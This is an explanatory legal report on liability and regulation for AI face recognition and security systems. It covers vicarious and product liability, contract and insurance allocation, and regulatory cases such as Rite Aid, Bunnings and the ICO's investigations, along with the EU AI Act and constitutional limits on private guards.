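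Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its workers commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was not careless. English courts ask whether the relationship was employment or something like it, and whether the wrong was closely connected with the job. Deliberate violence can meet the second test. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable after a worker at one of its petrol stations attacked a customer. The connection is easier to show for guards, since using force is sometimes part of their work.

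The rule doesn't normally extend to independent contractors, who are in business for themselves. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in 2020, when it refused to make Barclays Bank pay for sexual assaults allegedly committed by a self-employed doctor who had examined its recruits. A shop or mine that hires a security company can therefore often argue that the guard is the contractor's responsibility. The argument is weaker if the client directs the guards day to day, or chose a contractor it should have known was dangerous.

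It also fails where the client has a non-delegable duty, meaning the client may pay someone else to do the work but remains liable if they do it carelessly. English courts impose such duties on employers, and on schools and hospitals towards people in their care. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1938), where a miner was crushed underground, the House of Lords held that a mine owner could not escape its duty to provide a safe system of work by appointing a qualified manager. Courts in several US states hold shops liable for assaults and false arrests by outside guards they hire.

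Software fits none of these categories. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company, can be a defendant, and software has no property to pay with. It also can't commit the wrong on which vicarious liability depends. If a door locks and no employee has made a mistake, the claimant has to argue that the firm itself locked it, by installing the door and choosing when it would lock.

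In 2024 Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. The decision concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning seems sound, since a company that could avoid liability by blaming its machines would have a reason to employ fewer people. California has gone further with a statute, in force since January 2026, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove every element of the tort.

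### Suing the vendor for a defective product

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. In the United States it is mostly state law, and a product can be defective because of a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. It is less clear whether software counts as a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim over an algorithm that New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release before trial, holding that the algorithm was not a product under state law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI so far as they concerned the app's design. The answer for security software may vary by state.

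Antonyous Henin, who survived the Nashville school shooting, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, in May 2026 over the failure to detect the gun, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. Omnilert had advertised "unparalleled reliability" and says the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. Vendors now face claims both for missed guns and for false alerts, as in Baltimore County, so they cannot avoid lawsuits by making their detectors more or less sensitive.

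The European Union has added software to its product liability law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or first enter service after 8 December 2026, a cut-off that a May 2026 correction moved by a day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, in the directive's full text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), extend the new rules to software used through the cloud and treat AI providers as manufacturers.

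A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. If a product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it, which would matter to someone in Henin's position. A maker that designs a system capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. But nobody can reasonably expect a face matcher never to err, so one wrong match would not prove a defect. A claimant would have a stronger case by showing that the error rate was far higher than advertised, or that the system was designed to send guards after people before anyone had looked at the match.

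The larger change is that claims are easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, though the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example by lacking legally required logs, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

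The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover economic loss on its own, breaches of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may. It applies to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain rather than to those who merely use a product. It therefore applies to a security company only if the company builds its own system or substantially modifies someone else's, in which case the law treats it as a manufacturer.

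A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people sue the user of an AI system. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about AI systems and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records that Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Europeans harmed by a careless user of AI therefore depend on their own country's ordinary negligence rules.

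### How contracts move the bill

Firms in a security chain usually agree in advance who will bear such losses. Large clients commonly demand an indemnity, a promise of reimbursement, from their security contractors. Software vendors often cap their liability to customers at about a year's fees. The contractor in the middle can therefore owe an unlimited sum to its client while recovering very little from its supplier.

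These contracts don't bind the victim, who didn't sign them. The EU directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to an injured person by contract. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from using a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, so a sign saying "enter at your own risk" would not protect the mine. Contracts matter to the victim mainly when they leave the cost with a firm that can't pay it.

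Insurance may not pay for these injuries. Liability policies for guard companies often exclude assault and battery, or cover them only up to a low limit, although those are the claims a guard company is most likely to face. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning software that produces content such as text and images. These should not affect a face matcher. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies, covering almost any use of AI. A deployer that buys a policy without reading such clauses may learn that it is not covered only after a guard has injured someone.

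### The gate example in court

Suppose the mine is in England and employs the worker. There are four possible defendants.

| Defendant | Main claim | What the worker must prove | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Battery and false imprisonment | He restrained the worker (he must then justify it) | Drone video, incident report, medical notes |
| Security company | Vicarious liability; its own negligence | The guard was its employee and acted in the course of his job; or it ran the gate carelessly | Staff and training files, dispatch message, threshold setting, log of earlier false locks |
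| Mine | Breach of its duty as an employer | Access to work was unsafe because of carelessness by the mine or its contractor | Watchlist entry and picture, security contract, earlier complaints |
| Vendor | Negligence or product liability | The system was unsafe and this caused the injury | Match score, test results, default settings, manuals |

The worker's strongest claim is against the security company. The worker had committed no offence and was not trespassing, so the guard had no power to arrest or remove the worker. The guard could rely on self-defence only if he reasonably thought the worker was attacking him. The worker can win this claim without mentioning face recognition.

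The worker can use the 1938 coal case against the mine. The mine will argue that it hired a competent specialist, but that is a weak defence if the specialist was careless, because the mine's duty is non-delegable. The duty covers a badly run gate more clearly than a guard's deliberate violence, so the worker's better argument is that the gate was badly run, because the mine supplied an old photograph and a guard was sent before anyone had checked the match.

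The vendor will argue that its matcher performed within the published error rate and that a guard broke the arm. English product law offers the worker limited help, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 implements the old European rules and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software sold on its own. The Act would be easier to apply to a gate sold with the software built in. If the mine were in an EU country and the vendor had put the system on the market after 8 December 2026, the worker could use the new disclosure rules, and the guard's role would not reduce what the vendor owed. The worker would still have to convince the court that violence by a guard is a typical result of the defect.

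The worker's lawyer should immediately demand that all the firms preserve their records, because cameras often overwrite footage within weeks. In England the worker can also request their personal data, which should include the match and the watchlist comparison, and can ask a court to order disclosure before the suit begins. The worker may need a separate court order to identify the vendor. Nobody has publicly named the maker of the Peppermill's software, even after years of litigation.

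Suppose the judge awards £100,000 for the arm and the lost wages, and finds all four defendants liable for the same damage. Under English law, the worker can collect the full sum from any of them, but only once. The judge then divides responsibility among the defendants, say 60% to the security company and its guard, 25% to the mine and 15% to the vendor. If the worker collects from the security company, the company could in principle recover £25,000 from the mine and £15,000 from the vendor. But it has promised to indemnify the mine, and its contract with the vendor caps recovery at £5,000, so it bears £95,000. It could also seek a contribution from the guard, but employers rarely do.

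If the security company has no insurance and goes bankrupt, the worker can recover the full £100,000 from the mine. English law requires employers to insure against injuries to their own staff, so the mine should have insurance to cover this. The security company's indemnity to the mine would be nearly worthless, but the mine could still claim at least £15,000 from the vendor, because it never signed the contract that caps the vendor's liability.

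The same accident could turn out differently in the United States. Workers' compensation schemes pay injured employees' medical bills and part of their wages, but generally stop them from suing their own employer. In many states, each remaining defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. With the mine protected from a lawsuit and the security company bankrupt, the worker might collect workers' compensation and 15% of the award.

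### Being shut out

If the worker had found the gate locked and gone home, most of these claims would fail because nobody would have confined or touched them. Negligence claims usually fail for purely economic loss, such as a lost day's pay, and the EU directive excludes it too. If the mine employs the worker, the employment contract may entitle them to the wages. A subcontractor's employee would have to claim from the subcontractor, and a self-employed driver might have no claim.

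Shoppers are in a weaker position still, since a shop has no general duty to serve them. The harm can last, and one man whom Home Bargains wrongly ordered out told TechRadar that he was afraid to go into a shop afterwards. Facewatch sent over 50,000 alerts in one month in 2026 and describes its technology as 99.98% accurate, according to *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026). If that figure is the share of alerts that name the right person, about ten a month are wrong, not counting cases where the list includes an innocent person or staff approach the wrong customer. Each person wrongly accused has a small loss and probably doesn't know the others.

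Data protection law gives British victims their best claim. The Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR cover private face recognition (Big Brother Watch, *Facial recognition QA briefing*, 2026) and let people claim compensation for distress as well as lost money. In 2025 the Court of Appeal held that such claims need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The claimant must still prove that a firm broke the rules and work out which firm was responsible. The main target is the controller, the firm that decides why and how to use the data, and both the shop and the list operator may qualify. Awards for brief distress tend to be small, and in low-value cases the loser usually doesn't pay the winner's legal fees. Grouping many small claims is difficult because in 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked an attempt to claim a uniform sum from Google on behalf of millions of phone users without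 proving what each had suffered.

US shoppers have fewer options. When customers sued the department store Macy's for using the face-search company Clearview AI, a federal judge held that disclosing personal information was not by itself a loss of money or property under California's unfair competition law, according to Law Street Media's *MDL Court Allows Most Claims Against Macy’s to Proceed*. The judge allowed a claim that Macy's had used people's likenesses for commercial gain. Unusually, Illinois lets people claim fixed sums for unlawful collection of their face data without proving further harm.

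In England, claimants can get compensation for hurt feelings under discrimination law, and a system that wrongly flags Black shoppers more often than white ones could breach that law even if nobody intended it to. But the claimant needs error rates by race, which a single wrongly ejected customer doesn't have. The main US federal law on discrimination in public places covers hotels, restaurants and entertainment venues but not most shops, and private plaintiffs can use it to get court orders but not damages. A Black customer can seek damages under an older statute, but only by proving that the shop would have treated them differently had they not been Black. If a matching system makes more errors on people with darker skin and the shop neither knew nor cared, that claim will probably fail.

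## What have regulators required of firms that use these systems?

A regulator can act where a single victim's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. It can order the firm to hand over its alert logs, training materials and vendor contracts, which can reveal how often the system has made mistakes. It generally doesn't have to show that any particular person lost money, because the laws it enforces cover practices likely to cause harm, or the mishandling of data itself. It can also make a firm stop using a system, whereas a court hearing one customer's claim will usually award money and let the firm keep using the system. But the regulator chooses its own cases, and little of what it wins reaches the people the firm wronged.

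### The Rite Aid case

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of its shops from about 2012 to 2020. Its aim was to "drive and keep persons of interest out", according to the complaint the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed in December 2023. The FTC says employees uploaded pictures of people they believed had stolen or tried to steal, and managers told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' work phones. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant staff should ask the person to leave and call the police if they refused. Rite Aid didn't tell customers about the system and told employees to keep quiet about it.

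The FTC obtained records showing errors that no customer could have discovered, because each could have known only about the accusation made against them. In one five-day period, the system raised more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle, all for the same picture. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx enrolled someone whose picture then set off more than 1,000 alerts within a few months, 99% of them around Los Angeles.

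The complaint traced these errors to Rite Aid's choices. The company never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, although the vendor expressly refused to vouch for it. Employees enrolled blurred pictures that broke the company's quality rules. Their training mostly covered how to operate the system and barely mentioned false matches. Rite Aid later moved to software that let staff report a "bad match", but didn't check whether they did so and never measured how often alerts were wrong. False alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones, according to the FTC. Employees followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families. Bedoya (2023), then an FTC commissioner, drew attention to an 11-year-old girl whom an employee had stopped and searched because of a false match.

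Under US law, a business practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Rite Aid kept its system secret, so shoppers could hardly avoid it. The FTC also accused the company of breaking a 2010 order about data security. Rite Aid settled without admitting the allegations, so no judge ruled on them. The company told The Record that it had stopped using the technology before the investigation began.

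The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 5 March 2024, barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. Within 45 days the company had to delete the pictures it had collected, along with any algorithms it had built from them, and it had to tell the firms with which it had shared them to do the same. The order also set out what Rite Aid would have to do before using any other biometric security system, or face recognition once the ban had ended:

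- It had to test the system under realistic conditions before using it and every year afterwards, measure whether errors varied by race, sex, age or disability, and stop using it if a serious risk to consumers remained.
- It had to train operators every year, including on automation bias, and record what they did after each alert.
- It had to review the watchlist every month and remove any picture linked to two or more wrong alerts.
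- It had to notify people when it added them to the list or acted against them because of an alert, unless safety prevented this. It also had to acknowledge each complaint within seven days and answer it within a further 30.

If these duties had applied at the mine, the monthly review would have been the most useful. If a banned man's picture had already caused the gate to lock out the wrong worker twice, the security company would have had to delete the picture. But the order protects consumers and exempts systems that identify a company's own employees and contractors with their express consent, so an identical order might not cover the gate.

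The FTC's order against Rite Aid gives wrongly accused shoppers a right to an explanation but no money, partly because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't recover money for consumers under the provision it used to sue the company. The order's ban soon lost its practical effect because Rite Aid, which was already in bankruptcy when it settled, went bankrupt again and closed its last shops in October 2025.

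### American enforcement since Rite Aid

The FTC's next face recognition case was against a vendor, IntelliVision. According to the FTC, the final order prohibits the company from advertising its software as accurate or unbiased unless it has competent tests to support the claim. This mainly protects firms that buy the software, though shoppers benefit indirectly if a firm learns that the software performs poorly.

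The agency then changed direction. By April 2026 its privacy work had a new focus on companies selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and other "foreign adversaries", according to Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). Mondaq's *Privacy law recap 2025* explains that the agency's AI work concentrated on exaggerated advertising and the protection of minors. In December 2025 the agency withdrew an order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. That order had treated a vendor as responsible for supplying the means of deception, so its withdrawal suggests the FTC is now less likely to act against vendors of security software when customers misuse their products. The unfairness rule applied to Rite Aid remains in force, but the agency doesn't appear to have used it against another shop's face recognition since.

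States have the stronger biometric laws, and the best known is in Illinois. Its 2008 statute requires a private firm to give written notice and get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face or fingerprint. Anyone whose data a firm takes without consent can sue for $1,000 if the firm was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a claim against the amusement park Six Flags, which had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass, and held that he didn't need to have suffered any further harm. In 2023 the same court counted every scan as a separate violation, which exposed employers that used fingerprint time clocks to very large claims. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery per firm for repeated scans of the same kind.

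If the mine were in Illinois and nobody had asked for the worker's consent, the worker could collect from the security company without proving that the match was wrong or that the guard acted unlawfully. But the statute lets employers make consent a condition of the job, so a careful mine operator would have a signed form. It also exempts contractors while they work for a state agency or local government. Because the damages are for the missing consent, a shopper whom the system never flagged has the same claim as one whom guards threw out. The consent rule nearly bans watchlists in shops, because people whom a shop wants to exclude are unlikely to sign.

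Two cases against Facebook, now Meta, show how a right to sue affects who gets the money. In 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement for Illinois users whose faces the company had analysed, and each claimant received roughly $400. Texas later won $1.4 billion over similar conduct, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Agrees to $1.4B Settlement With Texas in Privacy Lawsuit*. Only the attorney general can sue under the Texas biometric law, and the money went to the state. But a right to sue is worth less against a small company. A federal judge approved a settlement with the face-search firm Clearview AI that gives the plaintiffs a 23% stake in the business. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported objectors who appealed, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

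Some places are stricter than Illinois, and others are much less strict. Erie County in New York State, which includes Buffalo, has banned businesses from collecting customers' biometric data in most commercial settings. The ban followed the news that the supermarket chain Wegmans was scanning faces in New York City, where a 2021 law requires shops to put up a sign. Lawrence Dupre, who introduced the county bill, first planned to copy the city's rule but came to think that a sign amounted to a permission slip, according to Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026). BTPM's *Poloncarz signs Erie County's biometrics privacy law into effect* (2026) reports that County Executive Mark Poloncarz signed the bill on 26 May 2026. Businesses have 30 days to correct a violation and then face fines of $1,000 a day for continuing to collect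 data, or up to $5,000 a day for not destroying the data they hold, according to Audacy's *Poloncarz signs biometrics bill into law in Erie County*. These fines don't help a shopper whom a store has already turned away. Washington State's 2017 biometric law exempts scanning done to prevent shoplifting and other theft, and The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) calls face recognition there "virtually unregulated".

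### Bunnings and the meaning of "necessary"

Australian regulators and judges have argued in more detail than American ones about whether a shop may scan everyone to find a few people. Bunnings, a hardware chain, used face recognition in about 60 shops in New South Wales and Victoria between November 2018 and November 2021. Its watchlist held a few hundred people it linked to violence, threats, organised theft or refund fraud, and some of the pictures came from state police. A match alerted an employee, who could call the police or remove the person. The system deleted everyone else's data within about four milliseconds, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*.

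In November 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act by using face recognition on its customers. Australian firms need consent to collect biometric data unless an exception applies. One exception covers a firm that has reason to suspect serious wrongdoing connected with its business and reasonably believes it must collect the data to respond. Kind accepted that face recognition might have been efficient and cheap, but called it "the most intrusive option" because it affected everyone who came in, not only high-risk individuals, according to *Bunnings breached Australians’ privacy with facial recognition tool*, published by her office, the OAIC. She also found that Bunnings had not properly informed its customers. She ordered the company not to repeat the conduct, to publish a statement about it, and to destroy the remaining data after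 a year.

Bunnings sought review by the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace an official's decision with its own. Much of the dispute was over the word "necessary". The Commissioner argued that it meant essential. Bunnings relied on the Commissioner's own guidelines, under which a measure must be more than helpful, desirable or convenient but needn't be indispensable. The tribunal agreed with Bunnings.

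The two sides also disagreed about what the system had to achieve. The Commissioner objected that it didn't address crime in the shops generally and could miss customers who covered their faces. Bunnings replied that it only wanted to stop known repeat offenders. On 4 February 2026, the tribunal accepted that narrower aim and asked whether the company's belief was reasonable in three respects, which Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* sets out. It found the technology suitable because there was evidence that it had significantly reduced theft. It found that Bunnings could reasonably believe nothing less intrusive would work, given what it had already tried and the layout of its shops, which sell axes and drills that customers can use as weapons. It also found the intrusion proportionate because the company restricted access to the data and deleted unmatched faces almost at once.

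The tribunal rejected the argument that data held for four milliseconds had never been collected, so the Privacy Act applied to every customer. It also upheld the findings on openness. Bunnings' first signs mentioned only video surveillance, and later ones said that this "may include facial recognition". Bunnings left the technology out of its privacy policy on the theory that mentioning it would warn offenders, but the tribunal thought a warning might deter them. The company also hadn't written a formal assessment of the privacy risks.

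The two rulings differ mainly in how much proof a firm needs. The Commissioner had treated "reasonable belief" almost as requiring proof that face recognition was necessary, while the tribunal asked only whether the company could reasonably have thought so, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC*. The tribunal's reading fits the words of the statute better, but it favours the firm, which chooses the system and produces much of the evidence that the system works. Critics fear that many other shops will now follow, as the title of Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* suggests. Few other shops could describe the same dangers, however, and the tribunal relied heavily on what was unusual about Bunnings.

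Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Kind, didn't appeal the Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings ruling, and told retailers to treat it as a case study "rather than a green light" (OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*). Her ruling against the discount chain Kmart, which had used face recognition to catch refund fraud, goes before the tribunal in early 2027 (OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*). New Zealand's Commissioner had earlier reached a result similar to the tribunal's in the Foodstuffs inquiry.

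The hundreds of thousands of people Bunnings scanned received no money. The Commissioner can award compensation, but OAIC's *Bunnings determination* lists none among her orders. Neither ruling was meant to decide whether staff had stopped a particular customer by mistake.

### What British and Spanish regulators have decided

British data protection law treats face templates as specially protected information, which a shop may use only if it meets an extra condition, such as preventing crime in the substantial public interest. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces that law, investigated Facewatch and closed the case in 2023 without formal action, after the company agreed to changes. These included more signs, fewer alerts and sharing data about a smaller group of offenders, according to Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition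 use sparks backlash*. Facewatch then promoted the outcome with the regulator's logo. The ICO told Facewatch to stop and said it hadn't given the company blanket approval.

In April 2025 the ICO said that retailers have a legitimate interest in using face recognition against crimes such as shoplifting (Biometric Update, *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting*). It expects each user to assess the risks and document its reasons (ICO, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*). In February 2026 it opened an investigation into the discount chain B&M, after staff at a Cardiff store wrongly told Byron Long, in front of other customers, that he was barred (Shipton 2026, *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*). The case may clarify how the ICO treats individual mistakes. The ICO can fine a firm or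 order it to change its practice, but it can't award Long compensation. A finding against B&M would give him much of the evidence he would need to claim it in court.

The ICO has been stricter about employees. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, because the company hadn't shown that it needed them when it could use ID cards instead. The mine would have to answer the same objection, though it could argue that a banned person can borrow someone else's card.

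Spain's data protection authority was much stricter with shops than the ICO, although it was applying essentially the same rules. In 2021 the supermarket chain Mercadona paid a fine of about €2.5 million, none of which went to the shoppers, for scanning everyone who entered some of its shops to find people whom courts had banned from them. Facewatch's list has no such court backing. The authority held that the chain was protecting a private interest, which couldn't justify processing everyone's biometric data.

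### Police and private cameras under the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. In practice, this mainly means live face recognition by police in streets, stations and shops. The exceptions cover searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, preventing terrorism and imminent threats to life, and locating suspects of certain listed crimes. Police who rely on an exception must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*.

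Whether this ban applies depends on the purpose of the scanning, not on who owns the cameras. The Act defines law enforcement as preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crime, by a law enforcement authority or on its behalf. A private body counts as such an authority if national law gives it public powers for those purposes. The ban would therefore cover a railway company whose guards have statutory police powers when it used live face recognition for that work. It would also cover a shopping centre that ran a police watchlist at the police's request. It would not cover a supermarket that looked for its own banned customers on its own behalf, even if it later reported a thief. A British service like Facewatch's police alerts would be harder to classify in the EU, because the shops start the search but the police receive the result. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban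 could help to settle such a case, but they aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, as Freshfields points out.

Private scanning outside the ban still needs a legal basis under data protection law, which was Mercadona's difficulty. The Act also classes it as "high-risk" if the system identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database, as a shop's watchlist cameras do. Software that looks for guns or for someone climbing a fence doesn't identify anyone, so a vendor like Omnilert would generally be exempt from the duties for high-risk systems.

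The mine's gate is harder to classify. The Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, including for access to premises. The security company would rely on that exclusion because the worker walked up to the gate and presented their face. The worker could reply that the gate also searched a list of banned people, which goes beyond confirming an identity. No court has ruled on this, but the worker probably has the better argument. The exclusion would cover a gate that only checked each face against that worker's own stored record.

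A firm that deploys a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the firm finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and report the problem. It must also tell employees before using such a system at work. Vendors must design remote identification systems so that nobody acts on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If this rule had applied to the gate at the mine, it would have addressed the central failure there, which was that the guard set out before anyone had looked at the match. Private shops and security companies don't normally have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights assessment, which is required mainly of public bodies and firms that provide public services.

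None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as watchlist cameras, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. It did not delay the ban on police use.

Once the duties apply, people will be able to complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. Anyone significantly affected by a deployer's decision will also have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The Act itself gives them no compensation, so they will have to use the explanation and the logs in a claim under another law, such as the new product liability rules.

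### Do guard licences cover machines?

No guard-licensing law in Britain or elsewhere appears to require a licence for software or robots, but some of the rules apply to the people and firms behind them.

In Britain, a contractor's employee who watches people through cameras in public places needs a surveillance licence. If software does the watching, there is no person to license. South Africa's law goes further by requiring firms to register with the industry's regulator if they install or service security equipment, including surveillance and access-control devices, or monitor its signals. If the mine were in South Africa, the firm that installed its face-matching gate would have to register, but the regulator wouldn't test how accurately the gate matched faces.

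California licenses companies that supply "a watchman, guard, patrolperson, or other person" to protect property. A vendor that rents out a patrol robot doesn't supply a person, but the statute also covers those who perform a watchman's service, so the state could argue that a robot patrol is such a service.

A licensing authority can suspend a violent guard or close a bad company, but that doesn't compensate the victim. California also requires guard companies to carry at least $1 million in liability insurance, which helps victims. If a robot vendor doesn't need a guard company licence, it doesn't need that insurance either, and someone its machine injures may have nobody to sue who can pay.

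## Do constitutional limits bind a private enforcer?

A regulator can make a shop stop using face recognition, but someone the shop has wrongly detained can seldom claim that it violated their constitutional rights. The US Constitution mainly limits what government may do. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, so a police officer needs probable cause to arrest someone, and the Fourteenth requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws. Neither amendment binds a private company's guard unless a court treats the guard's conduct as state action, meaning the government's own conduct.

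Victims have good reason to argue that constitutional limits bind private enforcers. Section 1983, an 1871 federal civil rights law, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while using state power. Winners can usually recover legal fees as well as damages, which can make a case worth a lawyer's time even if the client was held in a security office for only an hour.

### When a guard's conduct counts as the state's

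In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court listed three situations in which a private party may count as the state: it performs a function that only government has traditionally performed, the government compels it to act, or it acts jointly with the government. New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run public-access television channels, and the nonprofit had suspended two film producers. The justices held, five to four, that the Constitution's free speech guarantee didn't bind the nonprofit. They compared the city's choice to a licence or a contract and said that neither of these, nor heavy regulation, makes a firm part of the state by itself. A licence or a city contract is therefore not enough to subject a guard company to constitutional limits.

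The public function test rarely helps people whom guards have detained. The Supreme Court has found that "very few" functions qualify, such as running elections and governing a company town. Security work usually doesn't, because shopkeepers have always watched their own goods and ordinary citizens can make some arrests. The result can change if a state gives guards police powers. Michigan did so for some casino guards, and in *Romanski v. Detroit Entertainment* (2005) a federal appeals court held that one of them was a state actor when she detained a 72-year-old woman for picking up a five-cent token from a slot machine's tray. Guards in South Carolina might face the same argument, because state law gives them a sheriff's power of arrest on the property they protect.

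In *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963), the Supreme Court treated a store's exclusion of Black protesters from its lunch counter as the city's act because a city ordinance required segregated seating. Police had arrested the protesters for refusing to leave when the manager told them to. The ruling applied even if the manager would have excluded them without the ordinance. A law that made shops turn away everyone on a police watchlist would raise the same problem, but one that merely allowed shops to keep their own watchlists would not.

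The leading case on joint action is *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982). Lugar, who ran a truck stop in Virginia, owed money to a fuel supplier. State law let the supplier ask a court clerk to freeze his property before any hearing, and the county sheriff carried out the order. The Court held that the supplier was a state actor because it had joined with state officials in seizing the property. Lower courts have not extended this to a shop that only calls the police and describes what it saw, but a standing arrangement with the police can change the result. In *Smith v. Brookshire Brothers* (1975), an appeals court upheld a judgment against a Texas supermarket because the local police arrested anyone its staff accused of shoplifting, without investigating for themselves.

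Some guards have held public office while working for a private client. Collins, a detective agency employee, guarded Glen Echo, a Maryland amusement park that excluded Black visitors. The county had made him a deputy sheriff, apparently at the park's request. In 1960 he arrested five young Black protesters who were sitting on the carousel with valid tickets. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned their trespass convictions in *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964). It held that Collins's conduct was state action because he had state authority and claimed to be using it, even though he could have removed the protesters as a private employee. Justice Clark agreed, but wrote that it "might be a different case" if a private guard had ordered them out and filed the charges, and the police had come only afterwards to serve a warrant.

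When a shop alert leads to an arrest now, it usually does so in the way described in Clark's unanswered question. In the gate example, the worker would have a constitutional claim against a guard who was a deputy like Collins, but not against an ordinary guard on private land. The software would not change this, because a court would look at the authority of the people and firms that used it.

### What police may do with a private search

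Courts often exclude evidence that police obtain by violating the Fourth Amendment, but not evidence that a private person found without the government's help, even if that person broke the law to get it. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), people acting for McDowell's former employer forced open his safe and desk and later gave his papers to federal prosecutors. The Supreme Court let the prosecutors keep the papers because no official had taken part in the break-in. McDowell could still sue the people who took them.

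Police can repeat a private search without a warrant but can't go much beyond it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal drug agents. The agents could look inside again because doing so told them nothing the employees hadn't already learned. They could also run a chemical test, since it would show only whether the powder was cocaine. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), FBI agents unlawfully searched misdelivered films by watching them, because employees had only read the labels.

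Software makes this limit harder to apply, because it can flag something that nobody has looked at. Google's software matched four email attachments to known images of child abuse, and the company reported them without any employee opening them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an officer needed a warrant to open them. Two other appeals courts had allowed police to open files without a warrant in similar cases, partly because software that compares exact digital fingerprints almost never makes a mistake. Face matching is less reliable, so even those courts would have less reason to treat an unreviewed alert as a completed private search.

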